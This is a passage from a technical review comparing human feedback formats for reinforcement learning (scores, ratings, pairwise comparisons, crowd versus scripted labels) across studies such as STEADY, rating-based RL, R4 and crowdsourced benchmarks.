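The 8 ends up with the bad scores even though it is closer to the good group's average (9.5) than to the bad group's (6). By then the bad group is larger, so an unusual score shifts its average less, and the distance rule tends to put borderline scores in the larger group. The 8 also receives a heavier penalty than the 7, although it is the less critical score. In the formula Yu and colleagues print, scores on the side of their group's average nearer the other group get less weight than those on the far side, but their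 weight rises as they approach the other group. This may be a misprint, but it appears in both versions of the paper.

The last step can repair some of these mistakes. Suppose the worker now gives 30 tens. The good group becomes much larger than the bad group, and the next 7 joins it, while the earlier 8 is still in the bad group. If the worker then gives a 9, that score is within range of both groups, so STEADY moves the 7 to the bad group and the 8 to the good one.

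### Results from 225 agents

Yu and colleagues trained 45 agents on the good-or-bad labels, one for each worker. They trained another 180 on the scores, four for each worker, with the scores processed in a different way for each of the four. All the agents started untrained and learned from the same clips in the same order. Each then attempted the task ten times on the real robot. Returns could range from −50 to 14. An agent earned 10 points for pressing the button and gained or lost about half a point for each move toward or away from it.

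| What TAMER learned from | Average return compared with STEADY |
|---|---|
| Good-or-bad labels | 4.22 lower |
| Raw scores minus 5 | 5.12 lower |
| Scores turned into labels, with good meaning above 5 | 4.99 lower |
| Scores turned into labels, with good meaning above the worker's recent average | 6.07 lower |

All four differences are statistically significant. A gain of 4.22 is about 7% of the possible range, or roughly what an agent would gain by pressing the button in four more of every ten attempts.

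Without STEADY, scores had no advantage over good-or-bad labels. Agents that learned from raw scores did 0.9 points worse on average than agents that learned from labels, and converting the scores into labels in the two obvious ways didn't help.

The comparison between STEADY and raw scores is cleaner because both use the same ratings from the same workers and differ only in processing. The comparison with labels also changes the workers and the feedback format, and the labels were not filtered even though a third of the workers who gave them had drifted significantly. The experiment therefore shows that STEADY improves on raw scores, but it doesn't show that scores work better than good-or-bad labels when both are processed with equal care.

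It is also unclear which part of STEADY helped. The rule based on a worker's recent average also adapts to generous workers, yet it produced the worst agents, which suggests that STEADY's weights matter more than its adaptable boundary. Yu and colleagues could have tested this by training agents on STEADY's labels without its weights, but they didn't.

The researchers developed STEADY after studying these workers' answers and tested it on the same answers, so it may suit this group better than another. The task was also deliberately easy to understand. On a harder task, people might disagree about what counts as progress, and rescaling their scores can't fix that. The agents also learned from recordings, so no worker reacted to an agent that was improving. Knox and Stone expect trainers to raise their standards as an agent gets better. TAMER can follow such a change because each update moves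 its predictions toward the latest feedback, but STEADY keeps every old score in its groups and would adapt more and more slowly.

The filter helps TAMER, but it may do less for a method that learns a reward model and maximizes long-term return. *Deep TAMER* (2017), a neural-network version of TAMER, worked well in a bowling game, where nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes and every agent matched or beat its trainer's own play. But it does badly at continuous movement. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it reached a return of 33 on a walking task when learning from scores, while R-PEBBLE, a version of PEBBLE adapted to scores, reached 363.

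### What later work adds

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment or tested STEADY on new workers by late 2026, though several later studies bear on its conclusions.

Each of the 225 agents learned from one person, whereas most projects pool many people's answers. Kagrecha and colleagues studied pooling by using some workers' answers to predict the spread of answers among the rest. They compared a simple average with a neural network that could learn each worker's habits, such as usually being harsh. With good-or-bad answers, the network needed about 17 workers to predict as well as the simple average did with 18. It needed 44% fewer workers than the average on a 5-point scale and 54% fewer on an 11-point scale. When the aim was only to predict what share of people would answer positively, which is closer to what a reward model needs, the network needed 29% and 36% fewer workers on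 those two scales.

These results support the idea behind STEADY, that a score is more useful when the learner is told who gave it. But the network first had to train on about 1,000 questions that everyone had answered. Kagrecha and colleagues also made the good-or-bad answers by converting scores, so their study can't show whether people answer more carefully when they have only two choices.

People can also give feedback on an even finer scale. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) had 50 untrained people guide agents in three games for ten minutes by moving a mouse up and down a window, which gave a continuous stream of values. In the two harder games, the agents' success rates were up to 40 percentage points higher than with a version of Deep TAMER that used ordinary positive or negative feedback. But GUIDE also learned from the game's own reward and planned for long-term return,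 so the format may explain little of the improvement. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) shows that 50 evaluators of the same three games often gave very different values to nearly identical behaviour, and its method learns from preferences instead.

Reminding people how they scored similar clips may prevent inconsistent scores in the first place. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), people scoring a simulated button-pressing robot saw four similar clips they had already scored and could revise those scores. About 300 scores were enough to train a good policy, but only a few people took part, and none worked without the reminders.

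An agent can learn badly even from perfectly consistent scores. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 36 people to score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played Set, a game in which players find three matching cards. Nearly everyone gave top marks for a correct answer, but they gave partial credit for different things. Nine considered only how many of the right cards the robot had picked, seven considered only how many of the matching rules its choice satisfied, and 20 considered both.

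The researchers fitted a formula to each person's scores, used it to score millions of simulated choices without random error, and then trained a separate network on each formula. The networks' accuracy on new boards ranged from 3.2%, barely better than guessing, to 100%, and people who knew more about machine learning or the game were not significantly better teachers. People can apply a poor strategy as consistently as a good one, so showing them the same clip twice wouldn't reveal who gives unhelpful scores.

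## People rating single clips and people choosing between two

The workers in the hidden-repeat experiment gave labels or scores but never chose between two clips. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had the same people rate single clips and choose between two, with half an hour for each format. Fixing the time avoids a problem in the simulated studies, which gave every format the same number of labels regardless of how long a person would need to produce them.

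### From ratings to a reward model

White and colleagues train a reward model on ratings such as bad, OK and good. These ratings have an order but no fixed values, so the method has to determine the range of returns each one covers.

It first scales the predicted returns so that the lowest in the dataset becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the predictions run from −20 to 80, a clip with a predicted return of 30 has a scaled return of 0.5.

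The program then sets the boundaries between classes to match how often the person used each rating. Suppose someone has called five clips bad, three OK and two good. The program sorts the ten clips from lowest to highest scaled return and puts the first boundary halfway between the fifth and sixth clips, and the second halfway between the eighth and ninth. A harsh annotator's "good" therefore starts at a higher scaled return than a generous annotator's, if each person's ratings train a separate model.

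Finally, a formula gives the probability of each rating. For a clip with scaled return R and a class with lower boundary L and upper boundary U, the probability is proportional to

exp(−k(R − L)(R − U))

where k is a sharpness setting that reflects how noisy the ratings are. The product (R − L)(R − U) is negative if R lies inside the class and positive if it lies outside, so the class that contains R gets the highest probability. With three equal classes, a scaled return of 0.5 and a sharpness of 10, the calculation is:

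| Rating | Range | (R − L)(R − U) | exp(−10 × product) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 to 0.33 | 0.083 | 0.43 | 20% |
| OK | 0.33 to 0.67 | −0.028 | 1.32 | 60% |
| Good | 0.67 to 1 | 0.083 | 0.43 | 20% |

The middle class would get 93% at a sharpness of 30 but only 36% at a sharpness of 1, barely more than an even split. Training uses the same cross-entropy loss as for comparisons. In the example, the loss is 0.51 if the person said OK and 1.62 if they said bad or good.

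With only two classes and a boundary at B, the formula simplifies to

P(good) = 1 / [1 + exp(−k(R − B))]

This is the Bradley-Terry model for a comparison between the clip and an imaginary clip on the boundary between good and bad. An annotator who labels a clip good or bad is in effect comparing it with a standard in their mind instead of a second clip on the screen.

White and colleagues argue that people can use ratings to show that two clips are both bad, which they can't do with a comparison. But the loss doesn't preserve this information, because adding the same amount to every predicted return leaves the scaled returns, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The reward model learns from a rating roughly where a clip stands among all the others.

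### How many classes to offer

White and colleagues first tested the method with error-free simulated ratings, using 1,000 labels on Walker and 2,000 on Quadruped. On Walker, agents did better with more rating classes, and those trained with five or six classes beat agents trained on the same number of comparisons. On Quadruped, agents did worse with more classes, and ratings beat comparisons only with two or three classes.

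They suspected their method of generating the ratings, which divided the range of possible returns into equal bands. If a clip can earn up to 50 and there are six bands, almost all the clips from a robot that can barely stand will fall in the bottom band. Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add that the method collects its ratings early in training, when most behaviour is poor, so the higher rating classes stay nearly empty.

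But when Rose and colleagues ran Quadruped again with simulated ratings, six classes beat two at all five sharpness settings, with both the original formula and a new variant. With the original formula at a sharpness of 1, the return was 478 with six classes and 149 with two. So the earlier result doesn't show that Quadruped needs coarse ratings. Routine settings mattered about as much as the number of classes. On HalfCheetah with two classes, changing the function that each artificial neuron applies to its input raised the return from 130 to almost 300.

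Simulated raters also never find a scale confusing. A member of White and colleagues' team rated HalfCheetah clips using every number of classes from two to eight, and three agents were trained for each number. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. The researchers think people can give each class a clear meaning when there are only a few, but not when there are many. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one expert who knew what the experiment was testing.

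### Half an hour with each format

For the main human study, White and colleagues recruited 20 people with no prior knowledge of the simulated robots. Seven taught HalfCheetah to run to the right as fast as possible, seven taught Swimmer, a snake-like robot, to move forward, and six taught the one-legged Hopper to do a backflip. Everyone first saw example videos of good and bad behaviour and could practise. They then spent 30 minutes on each format, in random order, with a ten-minute break in between. The clips lasted one to two seconds. The agent kept training after the person had left.

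The study compared ratings of single clips with choices between two clips, but the ratings were only "good" or "bad", so it did not test whether non-experts benefit from the finer rating scales that the method allows.

People gave about 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. Both formats had two possible answers, so ratings could provide up to 61% more bits of information in the same time. But each comparison covers two clips, so people judged about 17.4 clips a minute when comparing and 14.0 when rating. On HalfCheetah, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the two clips often looked very similar.

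The extra labels did not clearly improve what the agents learned. White and colleagues describe the agents trained on ratings as similar to or better than those trained on comparisons, and on HalfCheetah the averages were similar. One person's ratings there trained an agent that ended with a return below −10, while all the other agents finished above zero, usually above 20. The researchers suggest that some people misunderstood the task, and they also plot the results for only the best three of the seven participants on each robot. Among these, ratings did consistently better. But this leaves out more than half of the people, including the one whose ratings failed, and a real project can't know in advance whose labels will train a good agent.

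The benchmark reward doesn't measure how well an agent does a backflip, so the researchers watched videos of the best agent from each format. Both agents could do the flip, and the researchers preferred the one trained on ratings. An expert from the research team also trained agents on HalfCheetah and Swimmer, once per task in each format. Ratings produced the better agent on both tasks, and in both formats the expert's agents were better than the non-experts'.

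Seven people per robot are too few to rank the formats. Suppose ratings had produced the better agent for six of the seven people. Even if the formats were equally good, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance one time in eight.

The questionnaire results favoured ratings more clearly. Participants found comparing more demanding and difficult than rating, felt more insecure and discouraged while doing it, and thought they had done it less successfully. Yet they liked the two formats equally, and one person preferred comparing because it was more challenging. White and colleagues give medians and quartiles but no significance tests. The ratings had only two classes, so the results may not apply to a ten-point scale.

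### The same ratings with a different loss

Later work shows how much the results depend on the method used to learn from the ratings. Wu, White and colleagues (2025) aren't quite right to object, in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, that the original loss ignores the order of the classes and penalizes mistaking a 3 for a 4 as much as mistaking it for a 1. The probability formula already places the classes along a line. In the three-class example, if the model gives a clip a scaled return of 0.9, the loss is 1.75 when the person rated it OK and 5.53 when they rated it bad.

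Their remedy was to turn each rating into a number and add a squared-error loss to the original loss, with the program learning the weights for the two. With 2,000 simulated ratings on each of six tasks, agents trained with the combined loss still consistently did better than those trained with the original.

R4, the method in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, drops the class boundaries. At each training step, it draws one clip from every rating class and ranks the clips by their predicted returns. The loss is the average squared difference between each clip's rank and its rating. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. It would be zero if the ranks matched the ratings.

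Ordinary ranks don't work for training a neural network, because a small change in a predicted return usually leaves them the same, so they don't show which way to adjust the network. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which change gradually with the predicted returns. For predicted returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the ordinary ranks are 1, 0 and 2, and the soft ranks are 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

R4's loss constrains the reward model less than White and colleagues' formula does. Their formula pulls all the clips in a middle class toward the centre of that class, even if some are better than others, and pulls clips in the bottom and top classes toward 0 and 1. It can therefore penalize the true reward. If the ratings contain no errors and the ranks are exact, the rewards that minimize R4's loss are exactly those that score every clip above all clips with lower ratings. R4 also draws one clip per class, which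 keeps many bad clips from outweighing a few good ones.

When ratings contain random errors, the loss fits the average rating a clip would receive, so the clips stay in the right order as long as better clips get higher ratings on average. The researchers tested this by moving some simulated ratings up or down by one class in a task where the two methods had performed about equally well without errors. R4 with 80% of ratings moved did about as well as White and colleagues' method with 10% moved.

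They also tested both rating methods against three that learn from comparisons: PEBBLE, SURF, and QPA, which selects clips close to the agent's current behaviour for comparison. Every method got the same number of simulated labels. The table shows average final returns over five runs.

| Task | R4 (ratings) | White and colleagues' method (ratings) | PEBBLE (comparisons) | SURF (comparisons) | QPA (comparisons) |
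|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
| Walker, standing | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
| HalfCheetah, running | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walking | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| Quadruped, running | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

On the walking task, R4 did best and White and colleagues' method did worst. Both use ratings, and all three comparison methods fell in between, so which format looks better there depends on which rating method is tested. In White and colleagues' own simulations, ratings with five or six classes had beaten comparisons on Walker.

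The table overstates the effect of the new loss alone. R4 also collected more of its labels early in training and chose clips differently, though it did about as well without these additions in two of three tasks. In the walking task, its simulated rater started with 16 classes and never confused them. A rating with 16 classes can convey up to four bits, compared with one for a choice between two clips.

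The cleanest test came from eight people, who rated fixed sets of clips of Hopper and of Reacher, a robot arm that moves its tip to a target. Seven rated Reacher clips and six rated Hopper clips. They chose their own number of classes, could add a lower one if they saw something worse than anything before, and could skip clips they were unsure about. They ended up using between four and 12 classes. The researchers then trained reward models on 100 ratings from each person with both losses:

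| Robot | Return with R4 | Return with White and colleagues' method | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −27.7 | −44.6 | 0.005 |
| Hopper | 1,410 | 724 | 0.006 |

The people, clips and ratings were the same, so the difference comes from the loss alone. Letting people choose so many classes may have hurt the older method, since some classes contained only one clip. But people who choose their own scale will often produce such data, so a method that can't use it is at a disadvantage in practice.

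Seven of the eight participants specialized in computing, including three in reinforcement learning, two in artificial intelligence and one in machine learning, so this was not a non-expert sample. No one compared clips, so the study can't be used to rank the formats. Participants reported a low average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but the researchers introduced that survey only after the first three people had finished, and there was no second format for comparison.

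### How demanding people find each format

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, measured workload in a much larger group of non-experts, 144 crowdworkers from Prolific. Half judged a simulated spacecraft landing and half judged captions for photographs. Each person used four feedback formats, in an order that varied between people, and answered five questions in each. In the landing task, the formats were giving a thumbs up or down, choosing the better of two clips, landing the craft with the keyboard, and marking the best part of a clip with a slider.

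The researchers asked people about mental effort and also had them press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. Slower reactions indicate that the main task takes up more attention. Marking the best part was the most demanding format and the hardest to use in both tasks. Thumbs up or down and demonstrations were the least demanding, and comparisons fell in between.

The sample of 72 people per task, each trying every format, is large enough to rank the formats by workload. The results match White and colleagues' smaller study, which also found that labelling one clip is easier than choosing between two. The good result for demonstrations depends on the task, since landing the craft took four keys, while a walking robot has six joints to control at once. The researchers trained no agents, so the ranking covers only how much work each format is for people.

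A format that people find easier to use doesn't necessarily produce better agents. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), expert users found ordinary comparisons easier than comparisons between groups of clips, but agents trained on the group comparisons had a 61% higher average return.

The wording of a question can also change the answers without changing the workload. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) asked 40 crowdworkers for a number from 0 to 100 at points during clips of a robot arm. Half scored how well the robot was doing, and half estimated how much of the task was complete. The two groups did not differ significantly in workload or in time, which averaged about 23 and 22 minutes.

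Another 36 crowdworkers watched the robot make tea. In one recording, it dropped the cup at the start and carried on through the remaining steps. By the end, the average score for quality was 91 and the average estimate of completion was 23. People seem to have scored the robot's latest movements, which looked fine, and a reward model trained on those scores would learn to give high reward for stirring when there is no tea. The estimates of completion also varied less between people, with a standard deviation of 16 compared with 28 for the quality scores. But they barely reflected whether the robot placed a cup on the table or dropped it there, so they would be a poor guide to how carefully it worked.

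For some people, the workload decides whether a format is usable at all. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, studied ten adults with partial or complete paralysis, who watched videos of a mobile robot fetching things in a kitchen. The aim was to find out how fast it should move, how often it should announce what it was doing and how far away it should stay. Everyone tried three formats in varying order:

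| Format | Average time | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire with fixed options | 4 min 10 s | All of it |
| Choosing between pairs of settings | 30 min (the limit) | About 41 of 153 pairs |
| Comments in their own words, spoken or typed | 6 min 16 s | All of it |

Comparisons took about 44 seconds each, so all 153 would have taken nearly two hours. On every part of the workload questionnaire, people reported a lower burden for free comments than for comparisons. Much of this difference is probably due to the number of comparisons, because the method aimed to cover every pair. A program that chose only the most informative pairs would have needed fewer, but Shankar and colleagues believe even that would be too many for these users.

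They measured the quality of the result only for free comments. A language model turned each person's remarks into rules, such as keeping a greater distance when approaching from the side, then converted the rules into decision trees. A second language model checked the trees' structure. Participants largely agreed that the settings suited them and said they would use the robot. Three occupational therapists judged the rules safe and faithful to what people had asked for. But the researchers never compared the robot's behaviour across the three formats, partly because nobody had finished the pairwise comparisons.

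These ten people are the robot's intended users, so they are more relevant than a larger group of students or engineers would be. Ten is enough to show that comparing every pair is impractical for people like them, but too few to rank free comments against the questionnaire. The questionnaire took less time. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher for the comments, but both of these averages became lower for the comments when one participant, who was already exhausted from the comparisons before starting the comments, was left out.

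## Crowd labels and computed labels on reinforcement learning benchmarks

Studies in which the same people try several formats tend to be small because every participant has to learn each format. The largest collections of crowd labels come from projects that used only comparisons and varied whether crowdworkers or a scripted annotator gave the answers. Two such projects appeared in 2024. They are relevant to all the simulations described so far, because those results apply to real projects only if computed labels train agents much as people's labels do.

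### Fifty votes on every pair

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk or run. They recruited 2,033 people in 46 countries through an internal crowdsourcing platform at Apple. Participants had to be able to read English, but their level of expertise is unknown because the platform keeps them anonymous. They gave about 280,000 answers, an average of 138 each.

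The agent first explored for 10,000 steps with no information about the task. Ten rounds of questions followed, one every 20,000 steps. In each round, the program picked 200 pairs of clips on which its reward models disagreed, and 50 people judged each pair. They could choose either clip, call the two equal or say that they couldn't tell. The most common answer became the label, but if that answer was "can't tell", the program dropped the pair. It dropped at most 27 pairs in a round, then trained the reward models on 100 of the remaining pairs, chosen at random. After the last round, at step 190,000, the agent trained for another 310,000 steps without new labels.

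Other agents learned from a scripted annotator that always chose the clip with the higher benchmark return. The table gives each agent's return as a share of the return at the same stage for an agent trained directly on the benchmark reward, averaged over ten runs.

| Stage | Standing, crowd | Standing, scripted | Walking, crowd | Walking, scripted | Running, crowd | Running, scripted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
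| After one round of labels (separate test) | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| Up to the last round | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Whole run | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

After one round, crowd labels had produced the better agent on all three tasks. This comparison isolates the effect of the labels, because every agent had behaved identically until then and both kinds of label concerned the same clips. But the lead didn't last, and averaged over all the training up to the last round, agents trained on the two kinds of label did equally well. The early scores also compare agents early in their training with a reference agent that had itself trained for only 20,000 steps.

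Once the questions stopped, the agents trained on scripted labels pulled ahead, with by far the largest lead in standing. The standard deviations at that stage are only 0.03 to 0.05, so even the gap in running is unlikely to be due to chance. However, all ten runs used answers from the same crowd, so their spread doesn't show how much the result would change with a different crowd.

### Why the crowd led early and fell behind late

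Metcalf and colleagues think ties explain the early lead. The crowd called some of the first pairs equal, while the script, which gave a tie only when the returns were exactly the same, never did. If two clips both show the robot flailing on the ground, with returns of 3.1 and 3.0, the script labels the first as better, and training widens the predicted gap between two equally useless clips. A tie would pull the two predictions together. The explanation is plausible and easy to test by having the script label pairs as ties when their returns are close, as B-Pref allows.

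They suggest that the late deficit arises because people struggle to choose once the robot is close to doing what it should, but their measurements of agreement give this little support. Fleiss' kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, on a scale where 0 means people agree no more often than chance and 1 means they always agree. If two people would agree 30% of the time by chance, that is a rise from 37% agreement to about 62%. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers instead suggest that choosing became easier.

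On the standing task, ties became steadily rarer, and by the eighth round people agreed strongly on most pairs. Yet standing had the lowest match between crowd and scripted labels over the course of training, and the largest late deficit. People were apparently agreeing on something other than the benchmark reward.

The size of the panels also makes carelessness an unlikely explanation for the mismatches. If each person independently had a 70% chance of picking the clip with the higher return, the majority of 50 would be right more than 99% of the time. In the first round, the crowd's label matched the script's on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Random mistakes can't produce that many mismatches unless the clips are nearly indistinguishable. Some of the mismatches are ties, which the script never gave, and the rest probably reflect shared ways of judging. A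 low match rate didn't necessarily affect how well agents learned. Agents trained on running, which had the lowest rate in that round, did almost equally well with either kind of label.

The instructions may have shaped those judgements. For walking, Metcalf and colleagues reused Christiano and colleagues' wording, which tells people to prefer the clip in which the robot moved further right. The agent that learned the walking task from crowd labels ran instead, with both feet off the ground at once, as one would expect if the judges rewarded distance.

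Another possible explanation doesn't involve the late labels. The gap opened when new labels stopped coming. As with Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent, the behaviour then moved beyond anything people had judged, and the model trained on crowd labels may have been less reliable there. More rounds of questions would have shown whether people could have corrected it.

### Keeping only the pairs people agree on

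After the first round, Metcalf and colleagues compared training on the 100 pairs with the most agreement among labelers, the 100 with the least, and a random 100. Random pairs scored higher than the most-agreed pairs for standing (0.66 versus 0.55) and walking (0.87 versus 0.56). For running, random pairs scored 1.01 and the most-agreed pairs 1.08, a difference within the spread between runs. The least-agreed pairs did worst on every task.

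The pairs everyone agrees on are often the obvious ones, so a reward model learns only about gross differences from them. Discarding the most similar pairs did help in simulations by Li and colleagues, but the program had mislabeled many of those pairs, whereas a crowd that calls two similar clips equal is giving correct information. The test of the most-agreed pairs was also weaker than it sounds. Only about 30 pairs had even moderate agreement at that stage, so the "most-agreed" group consisted mainly of pairs that divided people. Because there were only 173 usable pairs, the hundred most-agreed and the hundred least-agreed had 27 in common. A later round, when agreement was more common, would have allowed a better test.

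The researchers also didn't use the vote margins in training. A vote of 26 to 24 produced the same label as a vote of 50 to 0, although the margin shows how much better one clip is. Training on the share of votes would have kept this information.

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that scripted annotators are good enough for developing and comparing methods, at least until the last round of feedback. But they tested only one learning method. Computed labels are safe for comparing methods only if the methods rank in the same order under computed and crowd labels, and checking that requires an experiment with several methods.

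### Crowd labels on recorded robot data

Yuan and colleagues had roughly 100 inexperienced workers compare clips from 30 datasets, which together contain about 15 million steps of recorded behaviour. They gave the workers worked examples and discarded labels from those who did badly on check questions. They then trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it to assign a reward to every recorded step. Finally, they trained a policy on the recordings alone, without letting it act in the environment. Because the recordings never change, this design avoids a complication in Metcalf and colleagues' study, where the two kinds of agent soon produced different clips to judge.

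The researchers tried three training algorithms (IQL, CQL and TD3BC) and two kinds of reward model. One is a simple network that scores each step on its own. The other is a transformer that takes earlier steps into account and gives some steps more weight than others. The scores in the table are averages over three runs per dataset, on a scale where 0 is the score of an agent acting at random and 100 is that of an expert.

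| Datasets | Algorithm | Benchmark reward | Scripted, simple network | Crowd, simple network | Scripted, transformer | Crowd, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, hopping and running (9) | IQL | 82 | 74 | 73 | 70 | 69 |
| | CQL | 78 | 51 | 50 | 52 | 56 |
| | TD3BC | 76 | 75 | 52 | 63 | 72 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze (6) | IQL | 57 | 59 | 56 | 58 | 56 |
| | CQL | 51 | 29 | 37 | 46 | 50 |
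| | TD3BC | 19 | 28 | 24 | 22 | 25 |
| Robot hand (9) | IQL | 59 | 53 | 49 | 55 | 54 |
| | CQL | 2 | 42 | 40 | 42 | 42 |
| | TD3BC | 14 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

(TD3BC's benchmark-reward scores on the three Walker2d datasets are identical to IQL's, down to the standard deviations, which looks like a copying slip.)

With IQL, the steadiest algorithm, crowd labels scored slightly below scripted ones in every comparison, by at most about four points. The largest gap, on the robot hand, comes mostly from one hammering dataset, where crowd labels scored 91 with a standard deviation of 62, so one of the three runs probably failed.

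Results for the other algorithms are inconsistent. On the walking and running tasks, TD3BC scored 23 points lower with crowd labels than with scripted ones when the reward model was the simple network, but 8 points higher when it was the transformer. Yuan and colleagues note that crowd labels sometimes beat scripted ones with CQL and TD3BC, and suggest that a scripted annotator is short-sighted while people take a wider view. But a wider view should help with either network. On the robot hand, CQL scored 2 with the benchmark reward and about 42 with either kind of label, so an improvement over the benchmark reward needn't come from human insight.

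These results also cast doubt on using computed labels to choose a method. On the walking and running tasks with the simple network, TD3BC beats IQL by one point when the labels are scripted, but scores 52 to IQL's 73 when they come from a crowd.

Some of the datasets are poor tests of the labels. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained IQL on recordings with every reward set to zero. On the Walker2d dataset that mixes expert and half-trained behaviour, the agent still scored 101, compared with 110 with the benchmark reward. IQL stays close to the recorded actions, and half of those came from an expert. Yuan and colleagues' IQL agents all scored about 109 on the same dataset, whichever labels they were trained on.

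Labels matter more on a dataset from a half-trained Hopper, where IQL scored 28 with no reward and 88 with the benchmark reward. With the simple network, the crowd's labels led to a score of 87 and the script's to 70, but with the transformer, the crowd's labels led to 23 and the script's to 64. Either result alone could lead to a wrong conclusion about crowdworkers.

### Atari and driving

Yuan and colleagues also collected 2,000 comparisons for each of five Atari games and reported that crowd labels consistently outperformed scripted ones. The table shows average game scores and standard deviations over three runs.

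| Game | Benchmark reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 ± 7.8 | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 |
| Breakout | 79.9 ± 42.0 | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 |
| Enduro | 196.9 ± 4.9 | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 |
| Pong | 14.5 ± 2.6 | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 |
| Qbert | 11,013 ± 1,656 | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 |

Crowd labels have a clear advantage only in Breakout. In Boxing, Enduro and Pong, the difference is much smaller than the spread between runs. In Qbert the difference is large, but the ranges barely separate, and a rough t-test on the printed figures gives p ≈ 0.15, compared with 0.04 for Breakout. Crowd labels did come out ahead in all five games. If the two kinds of label were equally good, one or the other would lead in all five games one time in 16.

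The researchers think people notice details of play that the score leaves out. Breakout is a likely example. The player moves a paddle to keep a ball bouncing against a wall of bricks, and scores only when a brick breaks. Many short clips therefore contain few points or none, which leaves the script little basis for labeling them, but a person can still see whether the paddle is heading toward the ball.

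The driving tests are more informative than their size suggests, because they measure how often the car reaches its destination rather than how much benchmark reward it earns. This allows a fair comparison between labels from people and labels computed from the reward formula. The formula took several rounds of adjustment and combines items such as progress, a collision penalty of 40 points and a penalty of 1 point for each lane change.

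On a left turn across a junction, agents trained on crowd labels succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 53% for the benchmark reward and 52% for scripted labels. On an open three-lane road, the figures were 62%, 71% and 55%. When other cars cut in aggressively, they were 80%, 85% and 81%. Standard deviations were one to four percentage points, so crowd labels clearly did better than both alternatives on the left turn. On the open road, they did clearly worse than the benchmark reward but better than scripted labels.

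Yuan and colleagues describe the crowd-trained driver as more conservative and rule-following, and show a left turn in which it waits behind a stopped car that the other driver hits. Its average speeds don't consistently support this description, since it drove more slowly on the open road but slightly faster in the other two scenarios.

### Smaller tests of other formats

Yuan and colleagues' platform supports five feedback formats, but they tested only comparisons at scale and report no agents trained on ratings or boxes. Their benchmark, the largest crowdsourced one of this kind, therefore can't show which format works best.

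The researchers ran a small experiment with attribute comparisons. When they changed the trained agent's target strengths every 200 steps, the walking robot's speed and height changed accordingly. Five people watched three recordings made with "humanness" set to 0.1, 0.6 and 1. All five correctly identified the recording with the highest setting, and four identified the one with the lowest. Five people guessing would all identify the right recording only one time in 243, so the agent probably learned an attribute that people recognize as humanness. However, the test covered only three recordings of one robot and included no agent trained on overall preferences for comparison.

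Giving the policy predicted key moments as goals raised its score from 60 to 132 in a medium maze and from 97 to 151 in a large one. With three runs each, the score ranges barely avoid overlapping in the medium maze and do overlap in the large one. The agents also kept the maze's own reward, so the experiment tested key moments as an addition to that reward, not as a replacement for it.

Another test compared ways of choosing which pairs to show the workers. With only 100 crowd labels on the half-trained Hopper dataset, the agent scored 43 with random pairs and 63 with pairs on which several reward models disagreed. The paper also reports figures for a maze, but two of them are identical to results from other experiments in its main tables, so they are hard to trust.

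### When people contradict the benchmark reward

Apart from the driving tests, almost all of these scores measure benchmark return. That favours scripted labels, which are computed from the same formula as the return. An agent that faithfully learns a crowd's slightly different preferences will lose points.

When a person and a scripted annotator disagree, the person's label can serve the benchmark reward better. The script adds up only the reward inside the clip. Suppose robot A earns 3 points a step for 50 steps and is toppling as the clip ends, while robot B earns a steady 2. The script rates A higher, by 150 to 100. But A then falls and earns nothing more, while B walks for another 200 steps and finishes with 500. A person who sees that A is about to fall will choose B. That label counts as an error when scored by the clip's return, even though it matches the return over the whole episode.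 Yuan and colleagues instructed workers to judge clips this way.

This may partly explain why Luu and colleagues used human labels for the half-trained Hopper dataset but scripted labels for all their other main results. On the Hopper dataset, scripted labels remained ineffective with every method they compared, even in large quantities.

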